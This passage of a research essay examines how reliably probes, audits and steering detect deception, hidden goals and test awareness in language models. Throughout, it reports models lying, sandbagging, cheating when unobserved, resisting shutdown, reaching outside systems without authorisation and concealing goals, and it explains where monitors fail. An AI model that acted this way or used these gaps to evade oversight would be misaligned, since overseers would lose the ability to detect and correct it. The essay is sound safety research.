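When an assumption is in doubt, researchers can also report every answer consistent with the data. For example, if 10% of the labels are wrong, the deception probe's accuracy could be anywhere from 0.80 to 1.00. Sampling error widens this range. With the equivalent of 54 independent passages, the lower end falls to about 0.69. More templates would raise the lower end towards 0.80, but only better labels could narrow the range beyond that.

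Méloux and colleagues suggest describing a distribution over possible circuits instead of looking for a single true one. A researcher could discard circuits that do not reproduce the model's behaviour, then report how often each edge appears in the remaining circuits across resamples and settings.

### Reporting one result

A minimal honest report on the deception probe might read as follows, with invented figures for the checks not described above:

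> We estimated how often this probe correctly labels passages from new templates written in the same way as ours. It was right on 90% of 200 passages from 20 templates (95% interval 82% to 98%, allowing for correlation within templates). We compared 32 layers and chose one using separate templates. Retraining the probe with ten seeds gave accuracies between 89% and 91%. A probe on an untrained copy of the model scored 71%. People rejected 10 of 100 labels they checked. If 10% of all labels are wrong, the accuracy could be anywhere from 69% to 100%. We studied one model, and did not test other kinds of text or whether the model uses what the probe detects.

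Most of this takes little work to produce. The team needs the template behind each passage, a record of the layers it tried, a few extra training runs for a small classifier and some time from the people who check the labels. The number of layers tried matters because choosing the best of 32 on the test passages would make that layer look better than it is.

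## Oversight questions that current methods can answer

The team with the deception probe could put an interval around the probe's accuracy because they could collect more passages and check the labels. Overseers can answer other questions in the same way if the estimand is a rate or an average effect over a population they can sample. They also need to know the right answers for the sample, or be able to make the relevant change and measure its effect. The table gives five such questions. The newest figures on deception probes come from *Telling FIBS* by Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026), and those on fine-tuning from *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* by Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025).

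| Question | Estimand | Data needed | Main assumption | Best current result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Does this probe catch a known kind of deception? | Share of deceptive steps flagged at 1% false alarms | Labelled steps of both kinds | The deployed model deceives in the ways tested | Hollinsworth and colleagues: 66% to 92%, depending on the model |
| Does suppressing test awareness change how often a model misbehaves? | Change in the misbehaviour rate | Test scenarios and access to activations | The intervention changes nothing else that matters | About 8% instead of 0% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 |
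| What narrow subject was this model fine-tuned on? | Share of models whose subject an investigator names | Activations before and after fine-tuning | The model's training resembled that of the test models | Minder and colleagues: 91%, or 39% from chat alone |
| Does this classifier rely on a watermark? | Fall in AUROC when the watermark is uninformative | Images with and without it | The edited images are otherwise realistic | Clark and colleagues: from 0.92 to 0.79 |
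| Does this prompt have a harmful purpose? | AUROC on new prompts | Labelled prompts | New jailbreaks resemble the tested ones | Smith and colleagues: 0.999 |

Researchers can answer the watermark question using only the classifier's outputs. For the first three questions, they use a model's activations, and each result depends heavily on how they measured it.

### Catching deception at a fixed false-alarm rate

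In 2025, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues trained linear probes on the activations of models instructed to be honest or deceptive. According to *Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception* (2026), they then tested the probes in situations where a model deceived spontaneously, such as insider trading. They reported catching at least 96% of deceptive answers with a 1% false alarm rate. In *Did you lie?* (2026), Cooney, Africa and Irving could reproduce that figure only by copying an apparent mistake in the released code. When they corrected it, detection on a role-playing dataset fell from 96% to 73.2%.

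The code set the threshold using scores for words instead of scores for whole answers. The probe's score for an answer is the average of its word scores, so for a 1% false alarm rate, the threshold should be the average that 1% of harmless answers exceed. The code instead pooled the words of all the harmless answers and used the score that 1% of the words exceeded. Suppose 2 of 100 harmless answers are single words with high scores, and the rest are long answers with low scores. Those two words are far less than 1% of all the words, so the pooled threshold could flag both answers, which would be a 2% false alarm rate. Correcting the threshold lowered detection, so the original must have been too low, and the 96% detection rate must have come with more than 1% false alarms.

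Hollinsworth and colleagues tested probes on much newer models. They trained the probes on about 153,000 transcripts. In half of these, an assistant knowingly says something false, for example by giving a wrong answer and then insisting that it was accurate. They then tested the probes on agents using tools for ordinary tasks, some of which were also instructed to pursue a hidden side task. In one scenario, a user asks the agent to pay back friends after a holiday, and the agent also schedules a payment of 5,000 to another account and labels it as resort fees.

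After each step, the researchers added the question "Did you do anything the user did not ask you to do?" to the transcript. They filled in the answer "No", then "Yes", and took the difference between the probe's two scores. The table shows the share of steps that the best of four probes flagged after the side task began, in 14 scenarios from a test called SHADE-Arena.

| Model | 1% false alarms | 2% false alarms | 5% false alarms |
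|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-397B | 73.0% | 83.3% | 93.6% |
| Kimi K3 | 64.5% | 75.5% | 89.2% |
| Nemotron-3 Ultra | 45.6% | 63.7% | 78.9% |

These figures are somewhat optimistic, because the researchers set each threshold on the same steps they report. The best probe also differed between models. For Qwen and Kimi it was a complex probe that combines several layers and many words, but for Nemotron it was an average of simple linear probes. A team that had chosen the complex probe in advance would have caught only 29.1% of the steps on Nemotron at a 1% false alarm rate.

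The labels are imperfect too. A language model labelled each step, and when the researchers showed it the full transcripts in an audit, it kept 83% of its labels. Every step after the side task starts also counts as deceptive, even if the agent has gone back to ordinary work.

A false-alarm rate of 1% per step can also add up over a task. The Qwen agent averaged about 31 steps per run. If errors were independent, about 27% of honest runs of that length would set off at least one alarm.

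An overseer could instead have a language model read the transcript. On another set of tasks, BashArena, Claude Haiku 5.5 did this with an AUROC of 0.976, close to the complex probe's 0.980. But at a 1% false-alarm rate, Haiku caught 35% of the Qwen agent's steps and the probe caught 73%. AUROC averages over all thresholds, so monitors with similar AUROCs can perform very differently at the strict thresholds that monitoring requires. *AgentDecept* (2026) reports a similar problem with a probe for falsification, which had an AUROC of 0.979 but caught 56.8% of cases at a 2% false-alarm rate and only 18.9% at 1%.

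Probes did not always beat readers of the transcript. On Kimi K3 in SHADE-Arena, GPT-6.1 Sol caught 65.1% of the steps, slightly more than the best probe, though the probe takes far less compute to run. Some kinds of deception can be detected without either method. For example, a bank could compare the payments an agent scheduled with the ones the user requested.

### Unfamiliar kinds of deception

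Probes usually do worse on kinds of deception that were missing from their training data. In *The Geometry of Lies*, Al Zami, Shanaz and colleagues (2026) trained probes for Llama-3.3-70B on one dataset at a time. The probes had an average AUROC of 0.983 on the dataset they were trained on and 0.732 on the other five.

A probe's threshold may fail on a new dataset even when the probe still ranks most lies above honest answers. In one dataset, the model denies knowing the answers to hazardous questions that it can answer. A probe trained on pairs of honest and deceptive instructions had an AUROC of 0.936 on these lies, but at a threshold that flagged 1% of ordinary answers, it caught none of the 139. When Al Zami and colleagues set the thresholds on each dataset's own honest answers, none of six detectors caught more than 47% of the lies on any of four models.

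That dataset also shows how a probe can detect wording instead of lying. The sentence "I do not know the answer" is a lie only if the model knows. One direction, built from role-plays in which characters deny what they know, flagged 88% of the lies in the dataset but also 95% of the honest denials. A second direction, built by comparing questions that the model could answer with questions that nobody could, had an AUROC of 0.793 on 78 lies and 112 honest answers that all used exactly that sentence. Of the 1,000 random directions that Al Zami and colleagues used as a null model, 97.5% scored below 0.733. The second direction also beat random directions on Mistral and, narrowly, on Qwen, but not on Gemma, for which there were only 34 such lies.

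Lies that a model has learned in training are also difficult to detect. Cooney and colleagues fine-tuned models to conceal something, such as a belief about the user's gender, and kept only the lies where the model's written reasoning showed that it knew the truth. They measured balanced accuracy, the average of the share of lies caught and the share of honest answers passed. For probes like those of Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, the median fell from 0.85 on lies the researchers had prompted to 0.52 on these trained lies, close to guessing. The AUROC, which doesn't depend on a threshold, fell less, from 0.91 to 0.75, so the threshold was again part of the problem. A language model that read the reasoning scored 0.82, but it had an advantage because the researchers had used that reasoning to select the lies.

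More varied training data and larger probes seem to help. Hollinsworth and colleagues tested their probes on seven of these models and one of their own, and got AUROCs of 0.904 to 0.997 on five of the eight. But asking the model whether it had been truthful and comparing its probabilities for admitting and denying the lie worked about as well. The median AUROC was 0.913 for this simple method and 0.908 for their largest probe, so an overseer who can see those probabilities may not need the activations to detect lies.

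The result can also depend on the situation. The model that Hollinsworth and colleagues trained themselves promotes a fictional cloud provider, but only when the system prompt describes the user as a business customer. With business customers, the probe flagged 94% of the model's denials of this goal, with 2% false alarms. When the prompt described a free user, the model behaved normally, and the probe flagged 2% of the same denials. Hollinsworth and colleagues suggest that the model may not "believe" it has the goal with free users, in which case the denials are not lies.

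All of these tests require researchers to label the lies, which is often hard. When Cooney and colleagues used a language model to check an existing dataset, the model's judgments contradicted 34% of the lie labels. Smith and Chughtai (2025) argue that researchers don't yet have the examples needed to evaluate a detector of strategic deception. Training a separate probe for each type of deception is only a partial solution. In tests by Natarajan and colleagues, the probe meant for a given type was among the three best at detecting it in only 8 of 16 cases.

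### When fewer than one flag in a hundred is correct

Suppose a probe catches 95% of deceptive outputs with 1% false alarms, and one output in 10,000 is deceptive. Among a million outputs, 100 are deceptive and the probe flags 95 of them. It also flags 9,999 of the 999,900 honest ones. The probability that a flagged output is deceptive is therefore

$$\frac{0.95\times0.0001}{0.95\times0.0001+0.01\times0.9999}=\frac{95}{10{,}094}\approx0.94\%.$$

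If half of the outputs were deceptive, as in many test datasets, 99% of the same probe's flags would be correct.

A flag still raises the probability of deception by a factor of 94. But a developer who shut down the model or accused it of lying after every flag would be wrong more than 99% of the time. A minor, reversible response makes more sense, such as saving the transcript, delaying a payment or running a slower check.

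Suppose the second check catches 90% of the deceptive outputs it receives and wrongly flags 1% of the honest ones. It would flag about 86 deceptive outputs and 100 honest ones, so 46% of its flags would be correct. People could then review 186 cases instead of 10,094. This assumes that the two checks' errors are independent. If the second check also wrongly flagged 10% of the honest outputs that the probe had wrongly flagged, such as fiction or role-play, only about 8% of its flags would be correct.

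Lowering the false-alarm rate would also help, but the reduction would have to be large. For half of the probe's flags to be correct at the same detection rate, it could wrongly flag only about one in 10,500 honest outputs. To be 95% confident of a rate that low, a team would need to test about 32,000 independent honest outputs without a false alarm. The SHADE-Arena thresholds for Qwen come from 16,896 honest steps, many from the same runs and so not fully independent. Hollinsworth and colleagues also warn that false positives may be a problem in realistic deployments.

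Counting flags wouldn't show how common deception is either. With no deception, the probe would still raise about 10,000 flags per million outputs, compared with 10,094 in the example, and chance alone would make the count vary by about 100.

### Suppressing test awareness

A model that behaves well in every test may do so only because it recognises the tests. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) mentions an outside evaluator that declined to assess a frontier model's alignment because the model so often said it was being tested. To find out whether this awareness affects behaviour, researchers can steer against it. If $v$ is a direction that represents being tested and $m$ is 1 when the model misbehaves and 0 otherwise, the estimand is

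$$\mathbb{E}\big[m(h-\alpha v)\big]-\mathbb{E}\big[m(h)\big],$$

averaged over a stated set of scenarios. Researchers can estimate it by running each scenario with and without the steering.

For Claude Sonnet 4.5, the difference was about 8 percentage points, the figure the DeepMind team cited. The precision of such figures depends on the number of scenarios. If a model misbehaved in 8 of 100 independent scenarios, the 95% interval for the true rate would be about 4% to 15%. If it misbehaved in none, the interval would still extend up to 3.6%.

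The effect may differ for other models and other kinds of misbehaviour. In *Quantifying Self-Preservation Bias in Large Language Models* (2026), suppressing test awareness in Llama 3.3 Nemotron 49B left its rate of self-preserving behaviour almost unchanged. This is weak evidence that awareness doesn't matter, since the model mentioned being tested in only 0.8% of its answers before suppression. Steering towards test awareness lowered the self-preservation rate from 56.7% to 39.9%, but raised mentions of being tested only to 5.2%. The extra mentions are too few to account for the fall in self-preservation. Either the steering created awareness that the model didn't express, or it changed something else.

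The vector could have changed several other things. *Sycophancy Towards Researchers Drives Performative Misalignment* (2026) reports that steering a model towards flattery raised its test awareness about as much as steering it towards scheming did. If flattery and test awareness are linked, suppressing test awareness might also make a model less eager to please, which could change its behaviour even if it still recognised the test. A comparison with random vectors can't rule out a specific side effect like this, but researchers could check for it by measuring flattery and general competence with and without the steering.

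Test awareness may not be a single thing either. Zhuang and Aranguri (2026), in *Not All Eval-Awareness Is Equal*, examined Qwen3-32B's written reasoning about risky requests. The model complied 24 to 46 percentage points more often when it treated a request as a test of its ability to follow instructions than when it treated the request as a test of its limits. When they added text expressing one interpretation or the other to the start of the reasoning, compliance moved in the expected direction for 10 of the 11 texts.

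Two interventions could therefore suppress the same amount of test awareness and have opposite effects on compliance. Suppose the model complies with 70% of requests it takes for tests of ability, 40% of those it takes for tests of limits and 55% of the rest. If each of the first two groups makes up a quarter of requests, it complies with 55% overall. Removing only the first kind of awareness would lower this to about 51%, and removing only the second would raise it to about 59%, although either would halve total test awareness.

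Changing the prompt is sometimes a simpler test. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) describes a model whose outputs contain a marker when it responds to signs of being tested. Stating in the system prompt that the scenario was not an evaluation almost eliminated the marker on every dataset and worked better than steering vectors. Telling the model that it was deployed had a much weaker effect, perhaps because developers can also test a deployed model. An overseer without access to activations could compare misbehaviour with and without a statement that the scenario is not an evaluation. But other models may not believe the statement, so if behaviour stays the same, steering could still be worth trying.

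### Traces of narrow fine-tuning

A company that receives a model from another developer may want to know whether the model had additional training on a narrow subject. Minder and colleagues studied 33 models with such training. Twenty had learned false facts from synthetic documents, six gave bad advice on subjects such as medicine, six played a game in which they hinted at a secret word, and one had learned to express a preference for cats after training on lists of numbers.

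They ran each model and its original version on 10,000 random web texts and recorded the activations in the middle layer. For each of the first five positions $j$ in the text, they calculated the average difference

$$\bar\delta_j=\mathbb{E}_x\big[h_j^{\text{tuned}}(x)-h_j^{\text{original}}(x)\big].$$

The texts were unrelated to the fine-tuning, but the differences revealed its subject. When Minder and colleagues translated the differences into words, 20% to 80% of the top 20 words at the most informative position were relevant to that subject, depending on the type of model. When they used the differences as steering vectors, the models wrote text that resembled their training data. For example, one model that had learned false facts about baking responded to a request for a joke with a heading for a cake recipe.

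They then gave these results to GPT-5, which acted as an investigator and could also send a limited number of prompts to both versions of the model. Another language model graded the investigator's description of the fine-tuning from 1 to 5. A grade of 2 generally meant that the investigator had identified the broad subject, and higher grades required specific details.

| Information available | Grade of 2 or more | Grade of 4 or more |
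|---|---|---|
| Activation differences and 5 prompts | 91% | 30% |
| Activation differences only | 82% | 24% |
| 50 prompts, no activation differences | 39% | 1% |

The activation differences clearly helped, although the percentages are uncertain. Thirty successes in 33 models would give a 95% interval of about 76% to 97% if the models were independent. But the 20 models with false facts share only five sets of facts, so the true uncertainty is larger.

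All 33 models had narrow fine-tuning, so the 91% is a detection rate without a matching false-alarm rate. To decide whether a model had any such training, the company would also need to know how often the investigator names a subject in a model without narrow fine-tuning. Minder and colleagues found that broad training for chat left little or no trace, which is encouraging. The company might not need the exact version from before the fine-tuning, because on ten of the models, comparing with an earlier version that had not yet had chat training worked about as well.

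The traces seem to be a side effect of uniform training data. If all the training documents are about baking, the model can predict them better by always representing baking. To test this explanation, Minder and colleagues replaced the part of the activations along $\bar\delta_j$ with its value in the original model. This made three models worse at predicting their fine-tuning data and two of them better at predicting ordinary text. The traces largely faded when the training data were more varied. A clear trace is therefore good evidence of narrow training, but the absence of one is weak evidence that a model learned nothing unwanted from a broader mix.

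Sometimes talking to the model is enough. The investigator without activation differences did very well on the word-game models because the game was obvious from their replies. A company that can get the fine-tuning data from the developer could read a sample of it instead.

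## Oversight questions that current methods cannot answer

Minder and colleagues could score their investigator because they knew the training data of all 33 models, but nobody has correct answers to score against for a deployed model that may have a hidden goal.

A question that current methods cannot answer may still be answerable with other evidence. Joshi and colleagues give the example of two iron filings, one of them magnetised. Looking at the filings or weighing them will never show which one it is, but a magnet will. Until someone tests them with a magnet, the answer is *not identified by present evidence*. A question is *unanswerable* only if no evidence could settle it, for instance because its terms have no agreed meaning.

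| Question | Why present evidence doesn't settle it | What would help |
|---|---|---|
| Is this model free of hidden goals? | A search that finds nothing may simply have failed. | A measured chance that the search would have found such a goal |
| Does it believe what it says? | Nobody can label beliefs independently. | A definition of belief in terms of behaviour, with several different tests |
| Will this result hold for the next model? | The evidence comes from the current one. | Fresh tests of each version, or grounds to assume that nothing relevant changed |
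| Can it be trusted? | The question names no quantity to estimate. | Narrower questions, and a decision about how much risk is acceptable |

### Showing that a model has no hidden goal

Suppose a developer runs 3,000 independent trials and sees no misbehaviour. If the true rate is $p$, the chance of such a clean result is $(1-p)^{3000}$. The 95% upper limit is the rate at which this chance falls to 5%:

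$$p=1-0.05^{1/3000}\approx\frac{3}{3000}=0.1\%.$$

If testing shows only that a model's failure rate is below one in a thousand, as many as 10,000 of the next ten million similar conversations could still go wrong. Lowering that limit to one in a million would take about three million trials without a failure.

A limit estimated from trials applies only to inputs like the ones in those trials. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) describes a test environment in which Anthropic's Fable 5.2 cheated in 34% of runs. The rate fell to 7% when the prompt began with a line identifying the environment as part of a benchmark. These results are tentative, but a developer whose tests all looked like benchmarks could badly underestimate how often the model cheats elsewhere.

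A large sample can also leave out part of the population. In 2026, Anthropic scanned about 141,000 transcripts from cybersecurity evaluations and found three incidents in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real outside systems. The scan relied on an AI agent's search, which missed a set of transcripts containing a fourth incident.

A hidden goal might produce no misbehaviour at all during testing, so auditors also search for the goal itself. What a failed search is worth depends on how often it would have succeeded. Let $\pi$ be the probability of a hidden goal before the audit, $s$ the chance that the audit finds a goal that exists, and $f$ the chance that it reports one that doesn't. Then

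$$P(\text{goal}\mid\text{nothing found})=\frac{\pi(1-s)}{\pi(1-s)+(1-\pi)(1-f)}.$$

#### Audits of models with planted goals

To estimate $s$, researchers plant a goal in a model and ask auditors to find it. In 2025, Marks and colleagues did this with a model they had trained to exploit flaws in its reward. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the four teams found the hidden objective. With only four teams, the 95% interval for the success rate runs from 19% to 99%.

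Sheshadri and colleagues were able to run a larger test by replacing the human auditors with a language model, Claude Haiku 4.5. They built 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering every user or subtly favouring Russia's interests. They taught each version its behaviour through either example conversations or documents describing it, then trained it not to confess, using one of two methods. The auditor could chat with a model and use one additional tool. It then made ten guesses about the hidden behaviour, and the audit succeeded if any of them was right.

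| Additional tool | Successful audits |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Continuing raw text, with many generated prompts | 58.0% |
| Writing the user's next message, with many generated prompts | 53.2% |
| Completing a reply that the auditor has started, with many generated prompts | 51.6% |
| Steering towards honesty | 22.3% |

The three best tools use only text. On the easiest models, the five tools that use activations raised the success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on average. On models with the stronger training against confession, they lowered it by nearly 4 percentage points.

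Part of the problem was that the auditor didn't make full use of the evidence. One model cheated on programming tasks by hardcoding the expected answers. A sparse autoencoder revealed features about competitive programming problems, but the auditor still asked only general questions about puzzles and code. A more capable auditor might have made better use of the same evidence, so these figures reflect the auditor's skill as well as the tool's usefulness.

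In *AuditBench*, average success across tools was 51.3% on the easiest type of model and 22.2% on the hardest. Suppose a model has a 10% probability of having a hidden goal before the audit, and the audit never raises a false alarm. Finding nothing would lower that probability to about 5% at the higher success rate, but only to about 8% at the lower one. False alarms would make these reductions smaller, and *AuditBench* can't measure how often they would occur, because it contains no clean models and its auditor always makes ten guesses.

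*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) did include models that were not sandbagging. One team prepared five models. Two sandbagged, which meant that they underperformed on some tests unless the prompt contained a password. The other three had harmless behaviors, such as overusing double negatives, meant to mislead the auditors. After up to 160 person-hours with transcripts, prompts and probes, the auditors had wrongly flagged all three harmless models as sandbagging and missed one of the two that were. When they could also train the models, they classified two of the five correctly. Taylor and colleagues say they tested too few models to estimate detection rates.

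Measuring what the models could do was more successful than detecting sandbagging. Training on a single correct demonstration of a task brought out the sandbagging models' full performance on it. The same training sometimes improved models that were not sandbagging, so it is an unreliable detector, but it may be enough for a developer who only needs to know what a model can do. It is still unclear whether it would work as well on a model that underperforms for reasons of its own as on one that underperforms unless given a password.

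#### Planted goals and natural ones

These success rates apply to a natural hidden goal only if auditors would find it about as easily as a planted one. Researchers usually plant goals by narrow fine-tuning, which leaves traces that could make the planted goals easier to find.

In *The Model Organism Lottery*, Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) measured how much the method of planting a quirk in a model affects whether an investigator can identify it. They taught small models three harmless quirks, such as mentioning submarines in any military discussion. They used seven training methods and adjusted the training so that the resulting models showed each quirk about equally often. An investigator using *activation oracles*, which are language models trained to answer questions about another model's activations, identified the quirk 41.1% of the time on average. The average was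 16.3% for new models that picked up the quirks by training on the first models' outputs, and 10.8% for models that had learned the quirk as part of a broad stage of their original training.

The best results usually required comparing the model with a version that lacked the quirk, and a developer of a frontier model may have no such version.

However, planted goals are not always easier to find. Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026), in *How to train your model organism*, point out that planting a behaviour can damage a model's other abilities, and their results suggest that this damage can hide the behaviour. They re-examined 19 of the models from *The Model Organism Lottery* with the *logit lens*, which translates a network's internal activations into words. The lens revealed more about models that had kept more of their general knowledge (correlation 0.76). We therefore can't correct for planted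 goals being artificial by lowering every success rate by a fixed amount.

A developer could get closer to an answer by planting goals in copies of the model, using several methods, including those that make the goals hardest to find. Auditors would examine these copies and clean ones without knowing which were which, and their results would give both $s$ and $f$. The developer would still have to assume that a natural goal is no harder to find than the hardest planted ones. These audits can't prove that assumption, but discovering a natural goal that the same audit had missed would be strong evidence against it.

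### Whether a model believes what it says

Fable 5.2 sometimes claimed that its solutions used slightly different numbers from the ones in its code, and peralice calls this lying. The code shows that the claims were false, but they were lies only if the model in some sense knew they were false.

Nobody can observe what a model knows in this sense, so researchers who train a lie detector have to label its examples with a proxy, such as whether a statement is true, whether they told the model to lie, or whether the model's written reasoning mentions the truth. The detector's measured accuracy is its agreement with that proxy. People could recheck the labels for the 200 passages in the earlier example and calculate how much the errors might matter, but they can't recheck a label for belief, so they can't measure the gap between the proxy and the belief.

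Several substitutes for a label are available, and each needs a different assumption.

| Substitute | Assumption |
|---|---|
| What the model answers when it has no apparent reason to lie | It answers honestly there and believes the same thing elsewhere. |
| What it does when the belief would make a difference | Nothing else explains its actions. |
| A false fact that researchers taught it | It came to believe the fact and did not just learn to repeat it. |
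| A set of answers that are logically consistent, found without human labels | It represents no other consistent set, such as what most people think. |

For oversight, the model's actions are probably the most useful of these. Suppose an agent breaks into a company's server and writes that it believes the server is a simulation. Researchers could edit the transcript to add clear evidence that the server is real, then run the agent again from that point. If it continues anyway, the stated belief probably doesn't explain the break-in. A similar test works for intention. If an agent schedules a suspicious payment, researchers could block the payment and see whether the agent finds another way to send money to the same account.

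*Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) discusses a figure Anthropic published for Mythos 5.2. In 43% of audit transcripts, a language model judging the results of interpretability tools concluded that Mythos 5.2 internally treated the situation as a test and let this shape a choice. Letting awareness shape a choice is a causal effect, but the 43% measures how often the judge inferred one. As cheema complains, Anthropic gives little or no estimate of how much the awareness changes the model's behaviour. Estimating that would take an intervention, such as suppressing the awareness and repeating the audit.

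Anthropic also reports that Mythos 5 sometimes takes reckless actions for a user and that interpretability analyses indicate it "is aware that these actions are transgressive". Researchers could test this by giving the model permission for the same action and checking whether the internal signs of transgression disappear. They could also suppress those signs and see whether the model acts differently. Together, these tests treat awareness as an internal state that responds to the situation and affects behaviour. If "aware" means conscious experience, researchers don't agree on what evidence would count, and the question may be unanswerable.

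### Whether a result will hold for the next model

Findings about one model can go out of date within days. For Fable 5.1, the line about a benchmark barely changed the cheating rate, from 57% to 53%. Four days before writing about Fable 5.2, peralice published a post about how models often keep cheating even when a test is obvious.

Anyone who relies on an old test of a detector is making a stability assumption,

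$$P(\text{flag}\mid\text{deceptive},\text{new model})=P(\text{flag}\mid\text{deceptive},\text{old model}),$$

and the same for honest outputs. Neel Nanda has suggested when something like this might hold, in replies to readers of his 2025 essay *Interpretability will not reliably find deceptive AI*. He would expect interpretability methods to survive further training if it used only a small share of the total computing power and did not aim to break them. A reader objected that future models may learn continuously while in use. Nanda answered that a developer who could afford this could also afford to keep updating the tools. He was more pessimistic about new generations of models, and would be "shocked" if probes reached more than 99% confidence on unfamiliar inputs there.

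The evidence from planted goals supports his caution. When Szablewski and colleagues switched from one small base model to another, the training methods that produced the hardest cases sometimes changed. In *AuditBench*, the stronger training against confession targeted only what the models said, but it changed the average effect of the activation-based tools from helpful to harmful.

Training directly against a detector is worse, because it can remove the cases that the detector would have caught. Suppose a model deceives users in 2% of conversations and a probe catches 90% of these. The developer penalises flagged conversations until the probe flags none. If the other deceptive conversations are unaffected, the true rate is now 0.2%. That is an improvement, but the probe catches none of the remaining deception, so the absence of flags is no longer evidence that the model is honest. Training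 might instead make the model more honest in general, or teach it to conceal more, and the probe's scores alone can't show which has happened.

A developer can avoid much of this by retesting the detector on labelled examples from each new version, and by keeping at least one detector out of training altogether. Even the held-out detector becomes somewhat less useful if the developer trains 20 versions and releases whichever one passes. Joshi and colleagues hope that the theory of transport from causal inference could eventually replace some of this retesting. They list as an open question whether its criteria can predict, before anyone edits a model, which prompts the edit will work on.

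### Whether a model can be trusted

Trust in a model depends on the task and on what could go wrong. A model might be safe to use for summarising reports but not for controlling a bank account. An overseer therefore has to split the question of trust into narrower questions before there is anything to estimate.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) divides its case about the danger of misaligned models causing harm in high-stakes settings into eight claims. One is that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities. This claim can become an estimand, such as the share of forbidden side tasks a model completes without a monitor noticing. Another is that Anthropic has considered enough kinds of threat. This is much harder to test because it is a claim of absence, about dangers that nobody has thought of.

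A third claim is that severe, pervasive misalignment that Anthropic doesn't know about is "very unlikely". It rests on four arguments, based on experience with earlier models, experiments with deliberately bad training, the current models' training, and tests of their alignment. Anthropic concludes from each argument alone only that such misalignment is "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely". Together they can justify more confidence than any one of them, provided they would not all fail for the same reason. At least two could fail because models recognise tests: the argument from alignment tests and, if earlier models recognised tests too, the argument from experience with those models. Anthropic lists as a limitation that models may recognise tests more often than it believes.

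Sometimes a narrower question still has no answer. Anthropic tested whether a version of Mythos 5.1 without the usual refusals could run campaigns to influence people. The score fell in the range associated with one of Anthropic's risk thresholds, but the company called the result inconclusive because the test used simulated people and seemed too easy to distinguish between strong models. Better tests could change that, but someone would still have to decide how much risk is acceptable.

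### The dispute over finding deception

Amodei, the head of Anthropic, argued in *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025) that looking inside models might make it possible to systematically block all jailbreaks and identify what dangerous knowledge a model has. Many researchers have similarly argued that overseers should check a model's internal processes for deception, because a sufficiently capable model could give whatever answers its overseers wanted, but its internal processes would be much harder to fake.

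Nanda used to believe this but now thinks it involves judging the two approaches by different standards. Tests of behaviour have deep flaws, but so does interpretability. Its tools introduce errors, and networks store many concepts in overlapping patterns. It is also very hard to prove that a network has no deceptive circuit, because a researcher who finds none may have missed one. He concludes that neither approach is likely to provide highly reliable safeguards against superintelligence, where "highly reliable" might mean a 99.9% chance of preventing a catastrophe.

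A reader replied that someone who understood 99.9% of a model could run only that part and leave out anything hidden in the rest. Another answered that existing explanations cover small parts of a model and account for perhaps 20% to 50% of those parts. Nanda added that an autoencoder's reconstruction can carry over details nobody understands, so a part that looks understood might still contain the problem.

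Measuring whether deception rises or falls from one model to the next does not require proving that a model never deceives, but it does require a detector that works equally well on both models. If deception doubled from 1% to 2% of outputs while the share of deceptive outputs the detector caught fell from 80% to 20%, the share of all outputs correctly flagged as deceptive would fall from 0.8% to 0.4%.

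A third reply was that developers train models heavily to produce friendly-seeming outputs, so a model's internals may reveal more than its words. The results from *AuditBench*, where text-based tools did best, may not carry over to models trained this heavily. Researchers who work on *AI control* prefer not to rely on a model's internals or its words. They assume that the model may be deceptive and try to show that it could not do serious damage anyway, so they ask about its abilities instead of its goals.

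Nanda told the 80,000 Hours podcast that he had become "a big convert to probes", and he wants developers to combine several imperfect methods. As with the two-stage check for deceptive outputs, this helps most if the methods make different mistakes. In *AuditBench*, giving the auditor transcripts from Petri, an automated testing tool, raised the auditor's successes on one behaviour from 17 to 41 of 64 runs but lowered them on another from 60 to 37. Separate audits with and without the transcripts would therefore have covered more than either alone.

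Anthropic's public statements are closer to this position than to a claim that it can rule out deception by looking inside its models. Anthropic wrote that it did not believe Mythos Preview had "dangerous coherent goals" or was good enough at deception to invalidate the evidence. It also listed monitoring and security controls among its protections. The rest of the evidence depends on the assumption that the model is not that good at deception, and audits with planted goals could only partly test this assumption.

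Nanda's pessimistic forecast is about research by humans, and he is not very confident in it. He says he can't predict what large numbers of AI systems working on interpretability might discover, and he thinks such systems could well arrive before superintelligence.
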